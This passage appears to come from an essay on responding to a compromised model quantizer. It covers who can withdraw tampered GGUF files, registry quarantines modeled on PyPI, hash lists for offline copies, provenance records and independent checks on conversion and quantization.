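Ordinary incident response tends to end when the bad package is gone and the affected machines are clean, but the files a bad quantizer produced keep circulating. A compromised compiler causes the same problem for software. Debian, however, has the records to rebuild nearly all its packages, while most publishers of compressed models lack such records. Models therefore need records that let the existing incident system trace their files, rather than a separate system.

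### Who may order a withdrawal

A publisher can withdraw its own files, and a registry can remove anything it hosts. The original model's developer usually has no direct control over other people's compressed copies, and a tool's maintainers have none. Apart from regulators' limited powers to request a recall, nobody can order a withdrawal across several registries. In the worked case, llama.cpp's maintainers would know most about the fault but would have to ask Hugging Face, Ollama and dozens of publishers to act.

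Model registries could copy PyPI's practice of letting administrators quarantine a project, which stops people from easily installing it while someone investigates (PyPI, 2024). Reports from a group of trusted reporters carry more weight and can trigger a quarantine automatically, as happened with telnyx, a package that attackers compromised in the same campaign as LiteLLM. The response was not especially fast, since the bad version was available for 3 hours 42 minutes, but no administrator had to be on duty.

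The registry can reverse a temporary hold, so a hold needs less evidence than a permanent removal. A maintainer's announcement, confirmed by one independent rebuild, seems enough for a hold. Permanent removal should wait until the publisher has had a chance to respond, because otherwise someone could use false reports to take down a competitor's models.

### Whether to hold back files that might be affected

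PyPI normally quarantines one project at a time. A bad quantizer would affect files from many publishers, and the registry's operators would not know which files were bad. Suppose 6 of the 41 suspect repositories in the worked case contain bad files. Holding all 41 would block 35 good ones. If the registry had no upload dates and held all 181, it would block 175 good ones. Companies' systems that download a blocked model each time they start would stop working.

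The other choice is to leave the files available with a prominent warning. People who download models by hand would probably see it, but automated systems could keep loading a harmful model for weeks.

A reasonable compromise is to hold the files that name the bad release or match its output, and to label the rest with a warning that both people and software can read. Deployers could then decide whether their systems should refuse files with the warning. A registry might hold all 41 if the alteration could cause serious harm, such as making a coding model insert security flaws. Files with a complete signed manifest would avoid most of these holds and warnings, so publishers have a practical reason to provide one.

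### Reaching people with offline copies

A GGUF file works without an internet connection, and many people choose local models for that reason. Registries count downloads, but they can't contact everyone who has a file because they generally let people download public models without an account. Users may also have copied the file to other machines or renamed it.

A registry can help most by publishing a list of hashes from bad files that anyone can compare with their own. The list should include tensor hashes as well as whole-file hashes, so that repackaged copies also match. Programs such as llama.cpp and Ollama could download the list and check models on the user's computer, which would protect privacy better than sending each file's hash to a server. Someone would still have to copy the list to machines that never go online.

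Users can respond faster if they have recorded where each model came from. *Benchmarking LLM-Guided Control-Plane Policies for Backend Fault Isolation in HAProxy* (2026), a study of language models that manage network traffic, lists the repository, exact revision and download date of each of its 15 GGUF files in an appendix. If a publisher withdrew a revision, the researchers and anyone relying on their results could check within minutes whether the study had used it. Companies can keep the same record for every model they run.

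API customers depend on their host to tell them when a model it has served is withdrawn. A contract can require the host to report every such withdrawal and the dates on which it served the model.

### Whether independent second tools are worth the cost

LiteLLM's own system signed the project's October release, which shows why a check on a tool should not depend on the project that made it. Comparing the tool's output with that of an independent tool can catch this kind of problem, but the effort required differs greatly between conversion and quantization.

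Conversion should leave the weights unchanged, so a small, separate program can check it by reading both formats and comparing the numbers. For a model with 7 billion weights, reading the two 14 GB files takes about a minute on an ordinary fast disk. Registries could reasonably run this check on every conversion they host.

A second quantizer is much harder to justify. To produce identical files, it would have to copy every detail of llama.cpp's search for scales, and its developers would have to update it whenever llama.cpp changed. If they worked from llama.cpp's code, they might also copy its mistakes. If they designed their own method, the files would differ even if neither tool was compromised, so comparing them would prove little.

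Checks that take less work cover part of the risk. An independent program can restore the compressed weights and look for any that differ from the originals by much more than rounding would explain. At a scale of 0.1, rounding to the nearest code moves a weight by at most 0.05, so rounding alone can't account for a change of 0.3. Like the error limits in the IETF draft, this would catch only crude alterations.

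llama.cpp's maintainers could also quantize a fixed set of models with every new release and compare the hashes with those from the previous one. Any change that the release notes did not explain would need investigation before publication. An attacker could avoid the test by altering only models outside the set, so the maintainers should add some popular models chosen at random each time. The test would have to run on machines separate from the release system, since an attacker who controlled both could falsify the result.

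For most publishers, a separately compiled copy of the same quantizer is enough, even though it won't expose bad source code. A fully independent quantizer is worth the expense mainly for a registry or a large company whose compressed models reach millions of people. Even these organizations should put complete build records first, because the records help with every other step of the response.
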